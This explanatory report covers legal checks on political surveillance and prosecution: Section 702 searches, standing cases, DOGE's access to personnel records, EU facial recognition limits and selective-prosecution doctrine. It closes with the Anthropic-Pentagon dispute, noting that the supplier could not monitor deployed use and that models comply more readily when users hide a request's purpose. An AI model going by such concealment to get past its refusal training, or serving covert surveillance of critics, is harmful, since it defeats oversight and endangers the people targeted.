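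If an American journalist emails one of those targets, the agencies get the journalist's side of the conversation too. The National Security Agency (NSA) calls this "incidental" collection and has refused to estimate how much there is. The FBI can then search part of the collected material for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Most of the argument in Congress is about these searches, since few members object to surveilling foreigners abroad.

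The FBI has repeatedly broken the rules for these searches. An April 2022 surveillance court opinion, which the government released the following year, describes a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the search said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to satisfy the rules.

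FBI staff also searched for 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 racial justice protests, and for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026), from the conservative outlet Newsmax, mentions both groups, and the misuse has worried members of both parties. The court found that FBI staff had broken the search rules, but not that anyone had set out to harm the candidate or the protesters.

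The number of FBI searches for Americans has since fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had tightened its approval procedures, and Congress wrote them into law in 2024. The drop is some of the better evidence that rules can change what an agency does, although the figures come from the government and count all searches, proper or not. Searches also rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025, an increase the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called slight.

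AI could make these counts much less informative. The rules count a search as one for an American when somebody enters an American's name, number or address, and the system logs each entry. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that a language model matches meaning instead of exact words. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model may produce a name that nobody typed. The official count could then fall while the FBI examined more people.

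Intelligence reports normally replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must make a request that leaves a record. A model could work out the name from the surrounding details without any request. The same danger applies to material that agencies collect in bulk abroad under Executive Order 12333, which has fewer safeguards and no court supervision. Any analysis of AI by the surveillance court is classified, so these are warnings about what models could do rather than evidence of what agencies have done with them.

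### The fight over renewal

Officials credit Section 702 with helping prevent terrorist attacks, stop ransomware and slow the flow of fentanyl, as Grayer reports in *FISA* (2026). The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Officials also oppose requiring warrants for searches. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that agencies should not need a separate warrant to look at information they had already collected for intelligence purposes, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The FBI may also want to search before it has probable cause, for instance to find out whether foreign hackers have broken into an American company.

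Many reformers accept that the programme is valuable. Brad Knott, a Republican congressman who wants stronger protections, calls it "undeniably useful" against foreign attacks. They argue that the Fourth Amendment should apply when the government searches for an American's messages, however it obtained them. A warrant rule would have stopped the search on the 19,000 donors, because no judge could have found probable cause for all of them. It would also stop some legitimate early inquiries, unless it made exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent. A 2024 amendment with those exceptions failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

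In April 2026 the House passed a bill with milder changes. FBI staff would have needed a lawyer's approval and a written justification for searches aimed at Americans, and deliberate misuse would have carried up to five years in prison. The bill died in the Senate because of an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. Its prison terms would have raised the penalty for abuse, but the written justifications would have gone to the Director of National Intelligence, who works for the president, so that review would have done little to make punishment more likely if the president wanted the search.

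Congress passed two short extensions and then let the law lapse on 12 June 2026, partly because of a dispute over a nomination to an intelligence post. Surveillance continued after the lapse because the law allows collection until a certification expires, and the court had approved a one-year certification in March. The Brennan Center calculates that this certification expires on 17 March 2027, and companies must keep handing over data until then.

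In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. EFF and more than 25 other groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate, and asked for a warrant requirement and an end to purchases of commercial data. Congress had not renewed the law by early December.

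The new Democratic majority would probably reform Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to extend the law before that majority takes its seats. Some Democrats support the effort, although a president they oppose controls the intelligence agencies. Their support fits poorly with the theory that parties limit a government's powers when they fear how their opponents would use them.

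### Why targets of surveillance struggle to sue

A person who sues in a US federal court must have standing, which means showing that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that a court could remedy. Someone under secret surveillance usually cannot prove even the injury.

The Supreme Court set a precedent for lawsuits over the monitoring of critics in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights groups, opponents of the war and women's organisations, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Several activists sued, arguing that the programme's existence discouraged people from speaking out. The Court ruled against them by five votes to four, holding that a "subjective" chilling effect was not enough to sue and that they had to show a specific harm, either present or threatened. It did not decide whether the Army had acted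 lawfully.

In the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 itself. They often spoke to people abroad whom the agencies were likely to target, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Court, again by five to four, said that they had to show that interception was "certainly impending". It counted five things that would have to happen:

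- The government would have to target one of their foreign contacts.
- It would have to use Section 702 instead of some other power.
- The surveillance court would have to approve the procedures.
- The interception would have to succeed.
- The plaintiffs would have to be part of the conversation.

If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all five would be only 33 per cent. But a lawyer with ten such contacts would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one interception, if the chances were independent. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the harm was highly likely, and that courts often act on likelihoods. The majority also refused to count the cost of the flights, because people could then create standing by spending money in response to their fears.

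The majority suggested that a criminal defendant could bring a challenge instead, since the government had to notify defendants before using Section 702 evidence against them. But the Justice Department was not giving defendants that notice, and began to do so only later in 2013. A critic whom the government watches but never prosecutes still receives no notice.

A trial judge ordered the NSA to stop a wiretapping programme that President George W. Bush had authorised after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but an appeals court threw out the order in *ACLU v. NSA* (2007) because none of the plaintiffs had standing. In June 2025 another appeals court rejected a challenge by two documentary film groups to a rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that the groups had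 failed to show that winning the case would remedy the harm they described.

### How three unions got past the problem

In October 2025 the United Auto Workers and two unions representing teachers and communications workers sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the departments use AI and other automated tools to search the social media posts of foreigners lawfully in the country for views the government dislikes. It also alleges that officials publicly threaten to deport people who hold such views or revoke their visas. Officials have said that nobody has a right to a visa and that the government is removing supporters of terrorism.

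The government asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of standing. In reply, EFF (2026), which helps represent the unions, listed four injuries to their members: discrimination based on their opinions, coercive threats, demands to make their social media accounts public, and the loss of speech that other members had a right to hear. The unions could cite an announced penalty, whereas the activists in *Laird* had complained mainly about being watched.

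The unions' lawyers also sent the judge an April 2026 Supreme Court decision. First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a Christian group opposed to abortion, had brought that case over a New Jersey subpoena for its donors' names. Both left-wing and right-wing groups therefore have a stake in how courts treat fear of exposure.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions had two kinds of standing to sue, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The first, organisational standing, rests on harm to the union itself. The unions said that the programme had frightened people and made it harder to work with current and potential members. The second, associational standing, lets a group sue on behalf of members who could have sued themselves, provided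 that the case concerns the group's purpose and does not need each member to take part. Associational standing is especially useful to visa holders, who might attract the government's attention by suing in their own names.

Immigration law was another possible obstacle, because it limits lawsuits over deportation. The judge found that it did not block this case, which does not challenge anyone's removal (Clough, 2026, *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens*).

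The ruling only allows the case to continue. At this stage a judge generally assumes the complaint is true, so Hellerstein has not found that the programme works as the unions describe or that it is illegal. He has not ordered the government to stop anything. But the unions can now seek documents and testimony, which may show how much of the monitoring is automatic and how officials choose their targets.

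### DOGE and the personnel records

Another October ruling did find that officials had broken the law. The case concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that President Trump created in January 2025 to cut costs and modernise government computers. Within seven weeks the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles records on federal employees, had given 20 people connected with DOGE access to at least 14 of its systems. Most held personal information, and together the systems covered tens of millions of current, former and prospective employees. Federal workers and their unions sued.

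On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that this access had violated the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how agencies disclose personal records. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that OPM had granted access mostly in case DOGE needed the records later. The government said DOGE was modernising computer systems, but could not show how each person's duties related to the files they could open. A former OPM official testified that the agency could meet a new request for access within minutes, so it had little reason to grant access in advance. Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law* adds that Noah Peters, a senior adviser, completed the required security training more than nine months after losing access.

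Personnel files could help a government look for material to use against officials who resist its orders. But Cote ruled on access to the records, and did not find that anybody had used them against a political rival.

FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* reports that the workers want the court to order the deletion of any data that DOGE took. They have also asked the court to forbid OPM from sharing records merely because someone might need them in future. OPM replies that it investigated in May and June 2026, found no evidence that anyone had copied the workers' information out of its systems, and has tightened its rules.

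The workers cannot easily test that finding. Purifoy reports in *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* that Cote refused their request in December 2025 for more information about how DOGE had used the data. The main evidence about whether the records left the agency therefore comes from the agency itself, which broke the law.

Cote did not accept that OPM's new rules had made the case pointless. She noted that the old rules were adequate but officials had disregarded them, and that no procedure can bind people willing to ignore it. But she doubted that a further order was necessary, because most of the DOGE staff had left and the temporary organisation had closed in July. She asked both sides for their views and urged them to seek an agreement (Stieber 2026, *Clinton-Nominated Judge Says DOGE Illegally Accessed Data On Government Workers*).

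Another judge, John Bates, was less willing to rule without a trial in a case about DOGE's access to data at other agencies. He found the government's explanations "incompatible" with the evidence but refused the unions a final judgment. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that Bates thought a jury could believe the agencies' claim that they had applied their existing policies to new circumstances.

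### The European Union's limits on facial recognition

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer than any US federal law to forbidding the kind of surveillance used in the Moscow metro. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find people suspected of serious crimes listed in the act. Even then, the country must have passed its own law allowing it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

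The rules for searching recorded footage are looser than those for live identification and do not yet apply. They will let police use facial recognition to look for suspects in a wider range of offences, with approval from a judge or an administrative authority. Police may then be able to identify a protester from footage of a march and go to the protester's home days later.

The Act also bans systems that infer political opinions from a person's face or other biometric data. The ban does not cover software that infers them from what the person has written, which is usually much better evidence. Other EU law lets police process data about political opinions only when strictly necessary, but leaves national authorities and courts to decide what that means.

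The Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for national security. The exclusion depends on purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as intelligence services. A government could try to claim the exclusion by calling an opposition movement a security threat. The European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, and *Glukhin v. Russia* could help a protester who challenged the surveillance, but such a case takes years.

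Victims also have few ways to enforce the Act. They can complain to a national regulator, but the Act gives them no right to damages. It allows very large fines on companies, but each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary tested these limits almost as soon as the bans took effect. In March 2025 its parliament, controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, made it an offence to attend an assembly that broke the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children. The main target was Budapest's annual Pride march. People who attended a banned event could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the police could use facial recognition to identify them.

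Attending such a march is a minor offence and is not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes, so using the Hungarian system on the marchers would have been illegal if it counted as live facial recognition. But Hungarian police send still pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with a government database, so the government could argue that this was a search of recorded images. Civil liberties groups argued that the institute could return a match quickly enough for police to identify people during the event, and that the Act's definition of live use includes short delays. No court ruled on the question before the march.

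The police banned the 2025 march. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a city event, and well over 100,000 people took part on 28 June. In July the police said they would not punish people who had attended. In January 2026, a few months before Orbán lost power, prosecutors charged Karácsony over the march.

Weingast's model helps explain this outcome. The threat of identification might have deterred a few hundred marchers, but each extra person who turned up made a fine less likely for everyone else. Software could have made it easy to identify them all, but fining more than 100,000 people less than a year before an election would still have been politically difficult. Karácsony, as a single named opponent, was not protected by the size of the crowd.

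### Whether any ruling has ended a programme

In most of these cases, the courts ruled on who could sue or who could open a file, without deciding whether officials had monitored people because of their politics.

| Case | What the court decided | Did it find political abuse? | Effect on the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) | The activists could not sue | No | None; the Army had already cut the programme back |
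| *ACLU v. NSA* (2007) | The plaintiffs could not sue | No | Removed an order to stop the wiretapping |
| *Clapper v. Amnesty* (2013) | The plaintiffs could not sue | No | None |
| Visa policy on researchers (July 2026) | The policy probably discriminates by viewpoint | Provisionally | Suspended the policy |
| Unions' suit (October 2026) | The unions can sue | Not yet | None so far |
| DOGE's access to OPM records (October 2026) | The access was illegal | No | An early order restricted access; most of it had ended by the final ruling |

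The clearest recent example of a court stopping a government policy concerns immigration and does not depend on AI. The State Department told visa officers to look for applicants who had worked on content moderation, which the administration regards as censorship of Americans. It later extended the policy to foreign researchers already living in the United States, who could face deportation. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026) describes researchers who stopped working on the subject or would no longer discuss it in public. In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg found that this had injured their association, and he suspended the policy while the case continues.

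A judge has also struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter records to compare with immigration databases, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*. Both policies were public, so the plaintiffs knew what to challenge and can see whether the government obeys. If a court ordered an agency to stop secretly asking a model about the agency's critics, the plaintiffs would need access to the logs to check whether it had complied.

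Public exposure has sometimes curbed surveillance that the courts would not review. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, revealed the programme at issue in *Laird* in a January 1970 magazine article. The Army reduced it after the public and Congress reacted, more than a year before the Supreme Court ruled that the activists could not sue.

A leak can also give victims standing to sue. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over records of its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could prove that the government had its records. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the collection, but did not order the NSA to stop, because Congress was already debating it. Congress voted to end the bulk collection the next month.

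## Court tests for politically motivated prosecution

Personal records can also be the basis for a criminal charge. A defendant who believes the charge was politically motivated can ask a US court to dismiss it. But the defendant usually has to prove the prosecutor's motive, and most of the evidence for that is in the government's files.

### Searching only one side

In 2025 Fannie Mae hired the data analytics company Palantir to look for mortgage fraud with AI. As a trial, it gave Palantir four loan files from a fraud case. Fannie Mae's investigators had needed 60 days to detect the fraud in two of them, and the software took 10 seconds, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae partnership with Palantir will use AI technology*. This small trial shows how quickly the software can find fraud, but not how often it would flag an honest borrower.

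Similar software could compare a rival's tax returns with property registers, travel claims with phone locations, and every statement to Congress with old emails. Under federal law, a knowingly false statement to almost any federal official can be a crime, even if the speaker was not under oath. A search of enough records is likely to find a discrepancy even if the software makes no errors. A prosecutor can then allege fraud even if the discrepancy was an honest mistake.

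Suppose one politician in ten has wrongly described a second home on a mortgage form. The government has 50 rivals and 50 allies, and it checks only the rivals. It finds about five who made the error and charges them all. About five allies made the same error, but nobody checked them. Prosecutors can truthfully say they charged everyone they caught, even though the search was unfair.

### What the target has to prove

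| Claim | What it can achieve | What the target must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prosecution | Possible dismissal of the charge | Prosecutors spared similar people and had a discriminatory purpose |
| Vindictive prosecution | Possible dismissal of the charge | Prosecutors brought the charge to punish the use of a legal right |
| Retaliatory prosecution | Damages | Protected speech led to the charge, and there was no probable cause |
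| Retaliatory arrest | Damages | Protected speech led to the arrest, and there was no probable cause or an exception applies |

The leading case on selective prosecution is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Black defendants in a crack cocaine case pointed out that the defendant was black in all 24 similar cases the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. They asked to see the government's records on how it chose whom to charge. The Court refused because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. Courts presume that prosecutors act lawfully, and the justices did not want weak claims to take up prosecutors' time or reveal their strategy. Defendants therefore need some evidence of unequal treatment before they can see the government's files, even though those files are the most likely place to find it.

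The five rivals in the mortgage example would probably fail this test, because nobody knows which allies made the same error. An earlier case, *Wayte v. United States* (1985), suggests that a one-sided search may be lawful. The government prosecuted men who had not registered for the draft only if they reported themselves or others reported them, so it mostly caught open protesters. The Court allowed this because the government had not chosen the men for their protest. A search that began with a list of critics would be easier to challenge, if the defendant could obtain the list.

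The Supreme Court's *United States v. Goodwin* (1982) deals with vindictive prosecution. Goodwin faced minor charges after his car struck a police officer. After he decided not to plead guilty and asked for a jury trial, a different prosecutor obtained a felony indictment. The Court accepted that the government may not punish someone for using a legal right, but it refused to presume that this had happened, because prosecutors often have good reasons to change the charges before a trial. Goodwin therefore had to prove the prosecutor's actual motive, although the Court described motives as "complex and difficult to prove".

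Retaliation is official punishment of someone for protected speech or association. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), a businessman who had lobbied against Postal Service policy sued the postal inspectors who had pressed for his prosecution. The Supreme Court held that he had to prove the charges lacked probable cause. *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) extended this rule to arrests. The National Association for Public Defense's *Nieves v. Bartlett* describes two exceptions: an official policy of retaliation, and objective evidence that police did not arrest similar people who had not engaged in the same kind of speech.

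AI could make retaliation claims much harder to win. If a program finds a real discrepancy in a critic's records, it may give prosecutors the probable cause that defeats such a claim, even if they were looking for a reason to charge the critic.

The Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) made the exception for similar people somewhat easier to use. Sylvia Gonzalez, a city councillor in Texas, helped organise a petition to remove the city manager. Police later arrested her for allegedly taking the petition from the mayor's papers. She reviewed ten years of local charges under the same law, including 215 felony indictments, and found none for similar conduct. An appeals court had wanted her to identify specific people who did the same thing and were not arrested. The Supreme Court said her survey was a permissible kind of evidence and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide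 whether it was enough. Prosecutors had long since dropped the charges, but Gonzalez said the arrest had persuaded her to leave politics.

Public hearings also occasionally reveal how officials chose a target. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, with misleading Congress in 2023 about the investigation of a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. Prosecutors filed a complaint instead of asking a grand jury for an indictment, so they had to show probable cause at a public hearing. At the hearing, an FBI agent testified that the bureau's director, Kash Patel, had ordered the investigation of Floris and Benavides, and that it opened right after a Trump speech on election security. AP (2026) reports that Judge Zia Faruqui called the case "weaponization" and dismissed it.

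The judge formally ruled on the narrower ground that the government had failed to establish probable cause, according to extracts from the written opinion in Zuesse's *U.S. federal judge describes and exposes President Trump’s utter incompetence* (2026). If a grand jury had indicted the two officials, there would have been no hearing on probable cause, and the agent might never have testified in public.

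### The cases against James Comey and Letitia James

Trump fired James Comey as FBI director in 2017, while Comey was overseeing an investigation into possible links between Trump's campaign and Russia. In September 2025 Trump named Comey and Letitia James in a social media post demanding action from Attorney General Pam Bondi. Prosecutors have since brought three cases against Comey.

| Case | Allegation | Status |
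|---|---|---|
| Comey, September 2025 | Lied to Congress in 2020 about authorising leaks | Dismissed in November 2025; government appeal pending |
| Comey, April 2026 | Threatened Trump with a photo of seashells arranged as "86 47" | Trial moved to 2027; he has asked the judge to dismiss it |
| Comey, October 2026 | Had staff leak classified information to a reporter in 2016 | He has asked the judge to throw it out; no ruling at the 30 October hearing |
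| James, October 2025 | Misrepresented the use of a Virginia house to a lender | Dismissed in November 2025; government appeal pending |

Judge Cameron McGowan Currie dismissed the first Comey case and the James case because Lindsey Halligan's appointment was invalid. Halligan, a former personal lawyer to Trump who had never been a prosecutor, had obtained both indictments alone. The government says that any error was harmless and that Bondi later approved Halligan's actions. Comey and James deny wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases* (2026) notes that the courts had not yet ruled on either defendant's claim that the charges were vindictive.

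Foretek (2026) reports in *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* that two of the three appeal judges seemed to agree with Currie at a September hearing. The cases were still unresolved in late November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Chief Vows 'We Will Not Back Down'*.

Some evidence suggests that the charges were weak. Law & Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report* recounts that career prosecutors had opposed charging Comey. Garcia (2025), in a letter from Democrats in Congress, says that the US attorney whom Halligan replaced had found too little evidence to charge James. James's indictment also concerned a different property from the one in Pulte's original referral, according to Inman's *Pulte's Role In Mortgage Fraud Indictment Under Scrutiny* (2025). National Mortgage News' *Pulte makes new fraud allegations against New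 York AG James* reports that prosecutors tried twice more to indict James after the dismissal, and grand juries refused both times.

Grand juries have become a significant obstacle to such cases. They do not hear from defence lawyers and have traditionally approved almost every indictment prosecutors sought, but Faruqui wrote that grand jurors had refused more indictments in the past year than in the previous ten years combined.

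The government has tried to get around these checks. In its third case against James Comey, it filed a charging document that needs no grand jury and defended this as a way to extend the deadline for an indictment. Goldsmith's *DOJ's Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser* (2026) argues that the ten-year limit has passed because the law requires an indictment within that time. The Pulse of NH's *Judge hears arguments over James Comey's request* reports that prosecutors replied that some of their evidence dates from as late as April 2017, which could give them another six months. AP's *Lawyers for ex-FBI Director James Comey will ask a judge to block* (2026) reports that investigators had already examined the same leak twice and closed both inquiries without charges.

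A prosecutor's unlawful appointment also protected James in another investigation. The prosecutor, in New York, had demanded her office's files on its lawsuits against Trump and the National Rifle Association. In August 2026 an appeals court blocked the subpoenas because the prosecutor had no authority to issue them. The court did not decide whether the subpoenas were retaliation, according to RadarOnline's *Trump Probe Blow* (2026). Such rulings protect the target for now, but a properly appointed prosecutor could try again.

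### No documented role for AI

There is no public evidence that AI or automated data matching picked out Comey or James. Pulte referred James to prosecutors in April 2025, a month before Fannie Mae announced its deal with Palantir, according to Inman's *Fannie Mae Taps Palantir To Detect "Rampant" Mortgage Fraud* (2025). The charges against Comey concern testimony, a photograph and a newspaper story, and an investigator could have found all three without special software.

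The case of Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor, is less clear. Bloomberg's *Pulte Says Cook Allegation Part of Wide Mortgage-Fraud Crackdown* (2025) reports that Pulte mentioned Palantir when discussing Cook on television, but did not say that its software had found her loans. Accountable.US (2025), an advocacy group critical of Pulte, has asked whether Palantir played a part in the inquiries into James and Senator Adam Schiff, but offers no proof that it did. In Inman's *Pulte Dismisses Claims He is 'Weaponizing' Mortgage Fraud* (2025), Pulte says he would look at anyone suspected of mortgage fraud, whatever their party. Outsiders could test that claim if they had access to Fannie Mae's search records.

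### Complaints from conservatives

Conservatives made similar complaints about earlier investigations, including one about how the tax service chose which groups to examine. From 2010, its staff gave extra scrutiny to applications for tax-exempt status that contained names such as "Tea Party", a conservative movement. An inspector general called the criteria inappropriate in 2013, and in 2017 the government apologised and agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle a lawsuit. A later inspection found that staff had also used left-wing terms such as "Progressive". Prosecutors charged nobody. The written search terms proved how staff had chosen the groups but did not establish their motive.

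Trump says New York Attorney General Letitia James had political motives for suing him over business fraud. In 2022 a New York appeals court rejected his claim of selective treatment because his lawyers had not identified a similar company that escaped investigation. He later lost the fraud case, although an appeals court threw out the penalty of about half a billion dollars in August 2025. Trump's critics now have the same difficulty finding comparable cases.

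Daniel Wiesenfeld, a former prosecutor in James's office, has since accused it of choosing Trump as a target before looking for violations. He emailed this complaint to more than 2,000 colleagues in August 2026, and the office dismissed him in September. The office disputes his account, according to RadarOnline's *Letitia James Accused of 'Threatening' Former NY Prosecutor* (2026). It has also threatened him with professional discipline or legal action unless he destroys confidential documents that he says support the allegation. Turley (2026) discussed the complaint in a newspaper column, *Tish’s Personal Attorneys Targeting Her Political Enemies*. If the documents show what Wiesenfeld says, they are the kind of evidence that defendants rarely obtain.

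Republicans also object to the FBI's investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser. The inspector general also had access to private messages in which some FBI staff expressed hostility toward Trump, but found no documentary or testimonial evidence that bias had caused the bureau to open the investigation.

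In 2024 judges rejected claims of selective prosecution from Trump and Hunter Biden. That year a judge also dismissed one of Trump's federal cases, ruling that the special counsel, Jack Smith, had not been validly appointed. The cases against Comey and James were later dismissed for much the same reason.

### What officials risk

*Trump v. United States* gives a president especially strong protection when directing prosecutions. The Supreme Court treated investigating and prosecuting crimes as core executive powers, and held that Trump was absolutely immune from prosecution for his discussions with Justice Department officials. It also barred courts from examining a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. A president who ordered a rival's prosecution out of spite would therefore probably face no criminal penalty, even if the motive were proved. Under a 1982 ruling,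 the rival could not win damages from the president either.

Prosecutors are also immune from damages for the decision to bring charges. Investigators usually have only qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. John Mitchell, Nixon's attorney general, benefited from this rule after approving a warrantless wiretap in 1970. The Supreme Court ruled such wiretaps unconstitutional in 1972, but held in 1985 that the law had not been clear when Mitchell acted. An official who uses AI in a new way could also argue that the law was unclear.

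Federal officials are harder to sue. Gonzalez could sue under a civil rights law that covers state and local officials, but no equivalent law covers federal ones. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over retaliation for speech.

A later government could still prosecute subordinates, as Poland's has done, unless the president pardons them first. US presidents can pardon federal crimes before anyone brings charges. Pardons can also protect potential targets, as when Joe Biden pardoned General Mark Milley and members of the House committee that had investigated the attack on the Capitol in January 2025, to shield them from prosecution under Trump. A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes or prevent a lawyer from being disbarred.

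Professional discipline can be severe. North Carolina disbarred the prosecutor Mike Nifong in 2007 for misconduct in a false rape case he pursued during an election campaign. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer who altered an email used in the surveillance of Page, received probation and a one-year suspension from practice. But both had done something provably dishonest. The usual ethics rule forbids prosecutors from bringing charges they know lack probable cause, so a prosecutor who charges a real offence after a one-sided search may not break it. The rule constrains officials like Pulte even less, because they make referrals but do not act as lawyers.

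### Search logs and equal searches

A log could show whether officials searched a rival's files before or after they received a tip. It could also reveal a pattern that the charges alone would not. In the mortgage example, all five defendants would be rivals about 3 per cent of the time even if party made no difference. But the log would show that the agency had checked all 50 rivals and none of the 50 allies, which would almost never happen by chance.

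The log would still not provide the evidence *Armstrong* requires that an ally had made the same error. An equal-search rule, which would make the agency run the same check on everyone in a defined group, could provide it. The agency would find about five allies with the same error, and prosecutors would have to charge them too or explain why not. A random sample might be enough to show that the error was common and that prosecutors usually ignored it.

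Defendants would also need a right to see the results. Under *Armstrong*, they cannot use the ordinary rules of evidence to obtain internal government documents for a selective-prosecution claim, so Congress would have to require disclosure or let an independent inspector review the logs. For retaliatory arrests, Bidwell and Jaicomo (2024), who represented Gonzalez, argue that the Supreme Court's decision in her case allows any objective evidence. On that reading, a search log should qualify, though no court has yet ruled on this.

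Officials could still evade such rules by running the search on a private computer and having a friend submit the result as a tip, or by writing a neutral-looking rule that mainly catches their opponents. Officials with mixed motives could also say they would have charged the person anyway. Logs are much better evidence of how officials chose someone than of why they did.

Equal searches would also intrude on many people nobody suspects. Removing names until the software finds a serious discrepancy would reduce the harm, but the government would still be searching their records. A stricter rule would forbid officials from searching for any named person without prior evidence of an offence. This would protect rivals and allies alike. A judge could check compliance by comparing the dates of the evidence and the search, without deciding what the official was thinking.

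## AI suppliers that refuse: the Anthropic dispute and other cases

Most governments buy AI from private companies, so an official who wants to search a rival's records often needs a supplier's software, and the supplier can refuse. The dispute between the US government and Anthropic is the best-documented test of such a refusal so far, because two lawsuits have made much of the evidence public.

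### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed government users to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations with Claude. Its usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

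That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company also said that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy Americans' location records without a warrant, so a contract for all lawful uses would let them analyse those records with Claude. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

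Neither prohibition clearly covered a search for one senator or journalist. Anthropic was defending a limit on the scale of surveillance, so an official with a single target might not have violated it.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from covered government contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

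Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

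These orders went far beyond military contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), which suspended them in March, found that they would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, for example, and barred a company from being a defence contractor if its customer service chatbot ran on Claude. The government had never before applied the supply chain label to an American company.

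Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March of two designations under separate laws, so two courts became involved. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the written determination behind one of the designations until 19 March.

### A limit that Anthropic could not enforce

The prohibition on mass surveillance was only a promise in a contract. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon staff typed into Claude Gov, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. A monitoring feature gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If an officer had used Claude Gov to sort Americans by their political opinions, the company would probably have learned of it only through a leak.

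Anthropic had some influence through training, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before the customer receives it. But tests have shown that models comply more readily when users hide the purpose of a request, and the Pentagon examined each new version before approving it.

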